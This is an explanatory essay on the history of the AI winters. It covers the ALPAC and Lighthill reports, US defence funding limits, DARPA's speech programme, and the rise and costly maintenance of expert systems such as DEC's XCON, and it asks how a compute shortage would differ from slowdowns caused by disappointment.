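# What past AI winters show about how slowdowns change expectations and research

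## What an AI winter is and how a hardware shortage would differ

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence and public interest in it fall sharply and stay low for years. Historians of the field usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. The name plays on "nuclear winter", the long cold that some scientists expected after a nuclear war. It spread after a panel discussion among AI researchers in 1984.

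Both AI winters are usually attributed to disappointment. Researchers promised machines that could translate, reason or drive, the machines mostly couldn't, and funders lost patience. A slowdown could also come from a shortage of the chips or electricity that AI runs on, even while demand for them continued. How much the winters can teach us about such a shortage depends on which of their effects came from disappointment.

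### The main dates

Most of the dates below come from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, and from two columns by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College, with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, launches AI as a field.
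- 1962: ARPA, the US defence research agency (DARPA from 1972), opens a computing office and soon becomes the main funder of American AI.
- 1966: A US scientific panel reports badly on machine translation, and American money for it dries up.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill delivers a sceptical survey of AI to Britain's Science Research Council (SRC).
- 1974–1980: The usual dates for the first winter, though Haigh argues that it never happened.
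- 1983: In the middle of a commercial boom, DARPA announces its Strategic Computing Program and commits $1 billion to it over ten years.
- 1987: DARPA gives up the programme's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. The second winter usually starts here. Some accounts end it in 1993, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades.
- 2010s: Neural networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning, bring AI back to public attention.

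### What researchers were trying to build

The second winter was in large part the collapse of one particular method, so it helps to know what the methods were.

In symbolic AI, programmers encode facts as symbols and write logical rules that the program uses to draw new conclusions from them. By 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had built an early working example, the Logic Theorist, which could prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s.

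A neural network is a set of simulated neurons joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, without anyone writing rules for it.

An expert system is a kind of symbolic AI that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" would interview specialists such as doctors, write down candidate rules, run them on test cases, and go back to the specialists wherever the program went wrong. Mycin, which a Stanford team began developing in 1972, used such rules to help diagnose blood infections.

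Statistical methods estimate their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. At Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1970s, James and Janet Baker built a speech recogniser that relied on how likely it was that any two or three words would follow one another in spoken English. Most of their colleagues were giving their programs rules of grammar and facts about the speaker, and the Bakers' program soon began to beat them. (Neural networks also learn from data, so they count as statistical in this broad sense.)

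### Why a few funders mattered so much

Early AI needed big computers, and in the 1950s and 1960s the US government paid for most of them. It was the dominant funder and customer of electronic computing before 1960, according to the National Research Council, and federal money has also paid for the vast majority of computing research at American universities. Researchers had few other funders to turn to. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency one might expect to support this work, made few grants for computing research in those decades.

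ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The agency funded well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few stated objectives. This arrangement was comfortable for the researchers but fragile, because a change of policy in one office could affect most of the leading laboratories at once.

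Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, thinks another weakness may have mattered most. For its first few decades, AI produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so the field had no sales to fall back on if grants stopped. It therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. This gave researchers a constant incentive for hype, meaning public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

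Commercial money does not guarantee that a field will avoid a winter. Private investors were heavily involved in the 1980s boom, and a winter still followed. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the present one, Ted Senator argues that commercial potential drives the booms but that the busts hit research funding and research directions as well as investment.

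### Four things that can fall

Funding, public claims, the number of people working in AI, and technical progress can change at different times and even in different directions, but people who talk about an AI winter tend to treat them as one thing.

Funding is the easiest part of an AI winter to measure, but changes in funding don't always match the usual dates. In 1988, the year after the second winter is usually said to have begun, US federal spending on AI research was still rising, from $257 million to $274 million, according to the National Research Council. Budgets lag behind opinion, so spending on a programme can continue for a while after it loses support.

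Public discussion of AI, measured by word counts in English-language books, rose steeply in the 1980s and fell through the 1990s, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. By 2010, mentions of AI were less than a third as frequent as at their peak, and still falling. But the teaching of AI held up. In 1991, with the second winter well under way, the two main American computing societies published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student, though it gave the area only nine lecture hours. Funding did not fall in every country either. In South Korea, both AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

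Progress is much harder to measure because no single data series tracks it, but speech recognition shows that it can continue after a funder leaves. DARPA spent about $3 million a year on speech understanding from 1971, decided after five years that the programme had probably missed its goals, and declined to fund a second round. IBM and other companies kept working on the problem and made important advances. In *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, the historian Haigh argues more broadly that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it. Others might reasonably rank the decades differently, but his view can only be true if attention and progress are separate.

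### Three reasons for a slowdown

The most familiar kind of AI winter is capability-driven, which means it begins because AI systems fail to do what was promised. Machine translation is a small, clear example. American military and intelligence agencies had funded it generously, hoping to read Russian documents automatically. The 1966 panel, whose sponsors included the Department of Defense and the CIA, found that the machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the funding went away. In *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Eleanor Cummins quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said AI winters came "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver."

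A slowdown can also be a supply-driven pause, which begins because hardware or power is unavailable while customers and funders still want AI. The scarce input is compute, the processing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. For example, a company might have money in the bank and a long queue of customers for its AI service, with nobody disappointed in the technology, but its supplier can deliver only half the chips it ordered.

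The Bakers' later career gives some idea of what it is like to be held up by hardware. After leaving Carnegie Mellon they went to IBM, where they wrote a program that could recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but it took roughly an hour to decode one sentence on IBM's own large computer. They founded a company, Dragon Systems, in 1982 and supported it with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products that made the user pause between words. In 1997, once desktop computers had become fast enough, they released a program for natural speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The idea had survived a wait of about twenty years, partly because they had less ambitious products to sell in the meantime. The comparison is loose, because the Bakers were waiting for a machine that nobody could yet build, whereas in a shortage the machines exist but most people can't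 get enough of them.

Finally, developers can decide to stop. A laboratory with working systems, willing customers and plenty of chips might still halt training because it doesn't trust its own safeguards. Companies also stop for other reasons. IBM supported some of the earliest AI research, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for it, and the company became less interested. A developer that chose to stop can resume when it wants to, unlike one whose translation system doesn't work or whose chips haven't arrived.

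These causes are easy to confuse during a slowdown. In its 1983 programme, DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers improved. In effect, it believed that AI was short of hardware. Computers did improve, but much of the programme still disappointed, apart from speech recognition. Given this precedent, a claim that a struggling technology only needs more chips should come with a reason to expect a different result.

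People have also made the opposite mistake, blaming a method for failures that were partly due to a lack of computing power. In a leading 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences because no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes how cheap computers later let researchers run networks with many layers. Better training methods mattered as well. The same cheap computers had earlier helped displace expert systems.

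### What a shortage would change

Hardware kept improving through both winters. A researcher in 1990 might have had a smaller grant than in 1985, and might have avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in the application, but had a better computer. In a supply-driven pause, by contrast, computing power would stop growing while money and enthusiasm remained, at least at first.

Losing money and losing belief harm a field in different ways. If a funder cancels a grant, the project may close even though everyone involved still thinks it would have worked. A loss of belief also affects people whose budgets haven't been cut. For example, a student picks another subject, or a journal editor starts to find the topic slightly embarrassing. In past AI winters the two happened together, since sponsors withdrew money largely because they had stopped believing in the field, and the withdrawal gave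 everyone else a reason to doubt it.

For each effect of the AI winters, we have to ask whether it came from lost funding or lost belief in AI, and whether a compute shortage would cause it again even if funding and belief remained.

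## The Lighthill report and the funding cuts of the 1970s

Machine translation lost most of its American funding before either of the periods historians call AI winters. By 1964 the government agencies paying for it were worried about slow progress, and they asked seven scientists, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to investigate. The group, named the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, published its findings as ALPAC (1966).

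### What ALPAC measured and recommended

The committee judged machine translation as a practical product. In a draft of its findings, Pierce (1965) noted that sponsors had mostly funded the work to get practical results, so he asked whether it was close to making translation much cheaper or better, or to filling an unmet need. He defined machine translation strictly, as turning text in one language into useful text in another with no human translation or editing. Nobody had ever machine-translated general scientific text by that definition. After eight years of work, the best-known American project, at Georgetown University, tried to produce useful translations but still needed people to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

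The committee also had readers score human and machine translations of the same Russian passages, sentence by sentence, for how easy they were to understand and how much of the original meaning they kept. The human translations scored better.

The ALPAC report's recommendations were milder than its reputation. The committee wanted the government to support basic computer-based research on language and to improve human translation through machine aids, better reference works and better ways of judging quality. It saw no case for spending more on fully automatic translation.

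The sponsors mostly acted on the negative part of the report, though some had probably started leaving before the committee finished. When Nelson (1967) covered the report in *Science*, within about two months of its publication, only a few American institutions had machine translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years, and in *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) that American research virtually ended for "more than a decade". Both could be true, since a few people can keep working on small budgets.

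The damage to the field's reputation may have mattered more than the lost grants. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". The committee had shown only that the systems of the mid-1960s weren't worth buying, but many scientists concluded that machine translation itself was hopeless.

### Why the SRC asked Lighthill

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill to assess AI. The request, quoted in the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, covered the subject's "achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". Lighthill held the Cambridge chair of applied mathematics that Newton once held. He was an authority on fluid flow and had never worked on AI.

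The SRC published Lighthill's survey in 1973 together with four replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Lighthill explained that the council commissioned the survey because it was getting more and more AI grant applications, from so many disciplines that it needed a general view. The council also faced a possible large bill because Edinburgh, the biggest British centre, wanted to import a PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used.

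Edinburgh's senior researchers were also quarrelling. Donald Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory wanted to use computers to understand the mind. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007), who took over Gregory's group, writes that these disputes led the SRC to call in Lighthill. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the council was worried about the cost of American hardware and about British work not delivering what its leaders had promised.

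The survey may not have been fully independent. After going through Lighthill's papers, the historian Jon Agar concludes in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". Agar also attributes the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill once held back an important paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for engine designers. When the SRC chose him to judge a speculative field, it could probably guess what he would think of its less practical parts.

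Lighthill prepared the report quickly. Agar found that he charged for thirty-nine days of work at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40. Lighthill warned readers that the report gave a layman's personal view after two months of reading and conversation.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose.

Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as recognising printed characters, translating, assembling products or working out a chemical's structure. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling part of the brain or testing a theory of memory. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, though far fewer than their researchers had hoped.

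Category B lay between A, automation, and C, studies of the brain. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", though Lighthill counted programs with no physical body as robots. He put a program in B if it imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, so the category included programs that played chess or stacked toy blocks. In his view, this work deserved support mainly for what it could contribute to A and C. AI's unity as a field therefore depended on B, because without it automation belonged with engineering and the brain studies with biology.

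Agar thinks Lighthill must have got his scheme, directly or indirectly, from Michie's. In a survey for the SRC in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge with a question mark in the middle.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned search. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by trying sequences of steps. If a program has *n* options at every step and looks *r* steps ahead, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences. Researchers call this exponential growth the combinatorial explosion.

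Suppose a program has 30 options at each step, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. Suppose also that it can check a million sequences a second, far more than any chess program could in 1973.

| Steps ahead | Sequences with 30 options | Time needed | Sequences with 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under a thousandth of a second | 25 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds | 625 |
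| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 15,625 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days | 390,625 |
| 10 | 590 trillion | about 19 years | 9.8 million |

Faster hardware helps little when the number of possibilities multiplies at every step of a search. With about 30 options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster could search only about eight steps ahead in the time the slower one takes to search six. Writing about programs that prove mathematical theorems, Lighthill said that this combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If he was right, buying Edinburgh a bigger computer would not have solved AI's problems in 1973.

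The last column shows the usual remedy, heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding which options a program can ignore. If good heuristics cut 30 options to five, the program can look ten steps ahead in about ten seconds. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he pointed out that people had to supply them. Chess programs, for instance, scored positions with formulas that programmers had built from human chess knowledge, and even then the best programs played only as well as a decent English club player. Similarly, he argued that Dendral, a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements, succeeded because its designers had built detailed knowledge of chemistry into it.

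Chess later proved a weaker example than it had seemed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining heuristics with special hardware that searched around 200 million positions a second. So faster machines could make a difference, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### The verdict on B

Lighthill found category B encouraging only where programmers had drawn heavily on human knowledge of a narrow subject. He called the evidence on general-purpose problem solvers "wholly discouraging" and wrote that the goal seemed as remote as ever. He also reported a common view among people who had studied this work that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge.

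Lighthill addressed the best counterexample he could find, a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. It could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English, carry out instructions and ask about ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired the program and devoted a postscript to it. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat anyone who tried to extend the method to a much wider subject.

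Lighthill predicted that AI would split. Automation would join the industries that used it, brain studies would join biology and psychology, and category B would lose prestige and then funding.

### The replies

In his reply to Lighthill, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, redefined category B as basic research into what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He thought B had supplied the other categories with most of their useful ideas, including programming languages used well outside AI. He argued that robots had a scientific purpose too, because they exposed problems that researchers would otherwise miss. For example, nobody had realised how messy a real visual scene is until people connected cameras to computers. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that finding good heuristics was a large part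 of their job.

Sutherland was more critical of the British laboratories. He wrote that much of their work was about seven years behind that of the leading American centres, and that there were too few first-class people to justify spending, say, £1 million straight away. He wanted to send young researchers to America, bring some Americans over, and give any strong British group a PDP-10 computer.

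Michie disputed that gloomy picture of British research, but he mainly objected to Lighthill's method. Lighthill's survey listed about fifty people, but according to Michie, Lighthill had only read the papers of the leading Americans on the list and had never asked for their opinions. Michie also objected to treating robots as the point of category B. He saw them as test equipment, like the wind tunnels aircraft engineers build to test theories of airflow. Aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel, connects aircraft design to the study of birds, and AI was trying to develop the equivalent theory for intelligence.

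Lighthill had some support against Michie, both in computing and at Edinburgh. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, agreed with most of the survey. He thought the main value of AI was what it could show about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work.

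John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, answered separately in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of how problems and information are structured, regardless of who or what is solving the problem. Chess, for example, needs look-ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had also cited automatic aircraft landing, where conventional engineering had done better than AI. McCarthy replied that those systems relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a system that had to find an unprepared dirt strip and notice cows on it would need AI.

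McCarthy's list of his own field's faults is in some ways more damaging than Lighthill's. He complained that researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish it without explaining how the program worked. Others invented a general scheme for intelligence, predicted what it would achieve by a certain date, and were wrong. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, but he thought this was normal for a very hard subject and saw no reason to stop.

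I think the critics had the stronger argument about Lighthill's categories, because he never showed why a theory of intelligence couldn't be a goal in itself.

 They had less of an answer to his evidence on results, and McCarthy and Sutherland conceded a good deal of it.

### The Royal Institution debate

The BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), which hosts the recording, dates the debate to June 1973.

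Lighthill had argued that if category B were any good, it would have had more practical success by then. In an exchange that wasn't broadcast, McCarthy replied that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Turbulence was Lighthill's own subject, so McCarthy presumably expected the comparison to persuade him. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalls being "completely floored" and notes that other researchers carried on and made considerable advances. This is one participant's memory from some seventeen years later, and he misdates the debate to 1974. If it is accurate, Lighthill judged AI by the same impatient standard as his own field.

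### What happened at Edinburgh

Edinburgh University ran its own review of AI under the physicist Norman Feather. In 1974, on the review's advice, the university replaced its School of Artificial Intelligence and the school's separate departments with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, led by Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning. Michie moved to a small, separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

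Williams, Galanos and Yang report in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. This figure slightly overstates the decline, because two prominent members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, stayed at the university. Howe mentions that they moved to its computer science department that same year.

Research continued with fewer people. David Warren and his colleagues wrote an efficient version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language that later influenced a large Japanese computing project. They wrote it for the DECsystem-10, the new name for the PDP-10 that Michie had wanted, so Edinburgh researchers evidently got to use one eventually.

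It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused. Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted a decade, and Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly, but neither gives yearly funding figures. The quarrels at Edinburgh also began before the survey. Gregory had left in 1970, partly separate groups were already competing for computer time, and other departments with heavy teaching loads resented a group that did a lot of research and little teaching. Lighthill's verdict gave the SRC and the university a reason to act on problems they already knew about.

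Official attitudes to AI in Britain changed in 1982. That October, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed the field and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities (quoted in Agar). Lighthill still defended his report. A government computing programme began the next year, and Edinburgh's department grew from four academic staff to fifteen.

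### The American limit on military research

Researchers often blame the cuts in the United States on the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, which restricted the basic research that the Defense Department could fund. Accounts date it to either 1969 or 1973, and the statutes support 1969. The restriction is in section 203 of the military authorization act for the 1970 budget year, Public Law 91-121, which became law in November 1969. It barred the department from using money authorized by the act for any research project without a direct and apparent connection to a specific military function.

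Congress loosened the wording a year later, so the strict version applied to a single year's funding. Under Public Law 91-441, enacted in October 1970, the Secretary of Defense had only to judge that a project had a potential connection to a military function.

McCarthy nevertheless thought the amendment did lasting harm by pushing the Defense Department towards short projects. He gives no figures, but says that at one major American institution, which he doesn't name, people still discussed the projects from before the amendment, while the later ones had "sunk without a trace". The legal test itself had become easy to pass, so if the amendment did have this effect, it was probably because officials had learned to expect awkward questions from Congress.

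### DARPA's speech programme

The speech-understanding programme that DARPA began in 1971 shows what the more goal-directed style looked like. It had a five-year plan and cost $15 million in total. By the end, the research groups were supposed to have a system that could

- understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a restricted task and an artificial grammar;
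- get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time;
- run in a few times the length of the speech, on a computer doing 100 million instructions a second.

The speech scientist Dennis Klatt compared the programme's results in a 1977 review. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of test sentences, which met the target. A system from the research company BBN understood 44%, and one from the System Development Corporation 24%.

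Those scores aren't directly comparable, because the systems had different grammars. At a typical point in a sentence, Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 next words, while BBN's allowed nearly 200, so Harpy had a much easier search. Harpy was also slow. On the computers people had, it took about four minutes to process a three-second sentence.

DARPA could reasonably have judged its speech programme either a success or a failure. One system had met the written targets, but nobody could have used it to give spoken orders in real time. The agency took the more negative view and let the programme end, though it returned to speech research in the 1980s.

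### Did Lighthill cause the American cuts?

The dates make it unlikely that Lighthill's report caused the American funding cuts. It came out in early 1973, more than six years after the ALPAC report. Congress had passed its restriction on defence research in 1969, and DARPA had fixed the length of its speech programme before Lighthill started reading about AI.

Lighthill could still have influenced later decisions, such as DARPA's refusal to renew the speech work in 1976. American researchers took him seriously. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers about the report in May 1973, as Agar found in Michie's papers. Howe thinks confidence fell in the United States too, though less than in Britain. But McCarthy doubted that Lighthill did much harm "except to the British competitive position", and DARPA had its own reasons to be disappointed with the speech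 work. At most, Lighthill gave sceptical American officials another argument.

### Claims, institutions and priorities

Researchers were still making bold predictions when Lighthill did his survey. Some wrote to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy asked people who invented general schemes to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He followed his own advice in 1990, when he guessed that human-level performance in every area might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years.

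Part of the institutional change at Edinburgh was a move into undergraduate teaching, which gave AI a place in the university that didn't depend on one research council's opinion of its research. The 1966 department had depended on a large SRC grant and taught only postgraduates. Its successor began teaching undergraduates in 1974 and offered its first joint degree, with linguistics, in 1982. It also kept "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, despite Needham's suggestion that everyone forget the label.

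A request for an expensive computer helped bring on the Lighthill review. Sutherland and Michie both wrote that British groups needed a PDP-10 to run the programs that American laboratories were sharing. These groups still believed in their work but lacked suitable computers. A shortage of equipment can lead a funder to ask whether the research deserves the equipment at all, and in this case the review damaged confidence in the whole field.

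Research priorities moved towards narrower problems. Lighthill wanted researchers to work closely with the people who would use their results, and American military funders wanted shorter projects with definite targets. The shift also had a technical reason. Lighthill and his critics disagreed about why programs needed so much detailed human knowledge, but they agreed that the successful ones had it. Dendral, the chemistry program Lighthill had singled out for praise, was an early expert system.

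## The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Dendral had shown that a program could do useful scientific work if people put enough knowledge of chemistry into it. In the early 1980s, companies began building similar programs for their own offices and factories. The most famous one belonged to the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

### How an expert system works

Ordinary software contains expert knowledge too. A payroll program, for example, has tax rules built in. But *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that such a program can't use those rules to give tax advice, such as how much an employee would save with two more deductions, unless a programmer rewrites it. An expert system keeps its rules in a separate store, the knowledge base. Another part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply and carries them out.

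This separation meant that one engine could serve many subjects. A Stanford group removed the medical rules from Mycin to make Emycin, an empty "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own work. Start-ups were soon selling tools that companies could use to build expert systems by interviewing their own experts.

Suppose a company sells a small computer whose cabinet has two slots for circuit boards. The processor board and the memory board fill both slots. A customer orders this computer with a disk drive, and the company's expert system has four rules:

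1. IF the order has a disk drive but no controller board, THEN add a controller board.
2. IF a board has no slot and there is a free slot, THEN put the board in it.
3. IF a board has no slot and every slot is full, THEN add an extra cabinet.
4. IF there are two cabinets and no cable between them, THEN add a cable.

The engine finds a rule whose conditions are all true, follows its instruction, and then checks the rules again against the changed order.

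| Step | Situation | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The disk drive has no controller board | 1 | Add a controller board |
| 2 | The controller board has no slot, and both slots are full | 3 | Add an extra cabinet |
| 3 | The controller board has no slot, but the new cabinet has room | 2 | Put the board in the new cabinet |
| 4 | There are two cabinets and no cable | 4 | Add a cable |

(Rule 4 also applies at step 3. An engine needs some way of choosing, and this one takes the rule with the lower number.)

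After step 4 no rule applies, so the program stops. The customer gets three parts she forgot to order, and the computer works. Nobody had to write this sequence of steps in advance.

If the company launches a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 still adds a controller board, so the program also adds a cabinet and a cable that the customer doesn't need. A technician left with a spare cable might be the first to notice. Rule 4 added the cable, but the mistake is in rule 1, so somebody has to work back through the chain and give rule 1 another condition, which takes a minute or two with four rules.

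### XCON

DEC let customers choose from a long list of parts for its VAX computers, and many orders left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors had to check each order and write assembly instructions. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, says that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon started on the problem in December 1978. His program was called R1 at the university and XCON at DEC. According to *R1* (McDermott, 1980), he spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC staff and read two manuals. Within about four months he had a version that contained fewer than 200 rules about computers and could handle only the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing its output to DEC's experts. When they found a mistake, he looked for the rule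 responsible and either changed it or split it into two rules for different situations.

By June 1980 XCON had 772 rules. Later accounts usually give the figure as 480, the number of rules about configuring computers. The others held general knowledge that the program needed to use those rules.

In late 1979, six experts tested XCON on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott's team corrected the rules and ran the same orders again, and XCON got them all right. A fresh set of orders would have been a harder test, but by June 1980 the program had configured more than 500 orders in regular use.

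XCON mostly avoided the combinatorial explosion. A typical order took about 800 steps, and on average three rules could follow any given rule. With three options at each step, the number of possible sequences would have 382 digits. But XCON hardly had to search, because DEC's knowledge of its own products nearly always settled the next step. The one exception was the order of some parts on a shared connection, where the program sometimes had to try a few arrangements. This fits Lighthill's view that programs did well when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Because XCON relied on such knowledge, its ability to configure a VAX was no help with anything else.

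DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, a claim that Haigh repeats in Communications of the ACM. Some accounts instead give $40 million as the total for six years. XCON was the success story in almost every article and textbook about expert systems.

### Why maintenance cost so much

XCON kept growing after McDermott delivered it.

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
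| Early 1979 | fewer than 200, not counting general ones |
| June 1980 | 772 |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

XCON needed new rules and changes to old ones because DEC kept bringing out new products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or around twelve every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said that the program was getting harder to change.

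Each change is also harder to make in a larger rule base, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. With 772 rules there are about 298,000 possible pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. An eightfold increase in rules therefore meant about a 65-fold increase in pairs that might conflict. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, and nobody checked every pair, but it was hard to know which pairs mattered before a customer received the wrong cabinet.

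The engineers couldn't choose when to do this work either. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe a similar program at the telephone company AT&T in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. The program couldn't produce valid orders for a new product until it had been updated with information about that product, so engineers had to finish the updates by each launch. Wright and colleagues add that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. DEC divided the rules into modules so that different people could specialise, and developed a new programming language, RIME, to make changes easier.

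DEC also had to train people to maintain XCON. The first maintenance group was mostly engineers who weren't AI experts, and none of them knew the language McDermott had used. According to Polit, they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and he wrote this when XCON had fewer than half the rules it would have in 1987.

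By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a number Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by members of DEC's team. DEC could probably afford them. If each cost $150,000 a year with overheads, a generous guess, the total was under $9 million. But a company with a tenth of DEC's claimed savings would have lost money with even half as many staff.

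Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas in university and company laboratories, and start-ups sold both in the 1980s. Databases became a standard part of office computing, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses by selling them. Companies that bought expert-system software, however, had to hire new experts to maintain a product meant to replace experts, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

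### Japan, America and Britain

Governments joined the boom partly because other governments had.

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982, for ten years | several hundred million dollars | Fast computers that reason with logic, using many processors at once, and that people can talk to in ordinary language |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case |
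| Alvey (Britain) | announced 1983, ended 1990 | £350 million | Research in information technology, including expert systems |

Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, which drew on the Prolog language that Edinburgh had helped to develop. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind Dendral, then campaigned to convince Americans that the project was a serious economic threat. He argued that Japan had already overtaken the United States in making televisions and motorcycles, and that computers could be next. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future." Feigenbaum may well have believed this, but he also co-founded three AI companies and would have gained from a national programme in his speciality.

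The American response, Strategic Computing, was unusually broad. War on the Rocks describes the plan as a pyramid, with chips and computer designs at the bottom and advances moving up through connecting layers. DARPA funded each layer separately but expected them to fit together. For example, a vehicle that could drive itself across country needed fast processors, computer vision and reasoning software at roughly the same time.

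Britain nearly joined Japan's Fifth Generation project. Japan invited it to take part, and in October 1981 a delegation of British officials, academics and business people went to Japan to discuss working together. Britain set up Alvey instead, and the European Community started its own programme, ESPRIT.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industry research consortium with government sponsorship, supported Cyc, the most ambitious knowledge base of the time. Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that people would first have to enter an encyclopedia's worth of facts, which would take about 2,000 person-years.

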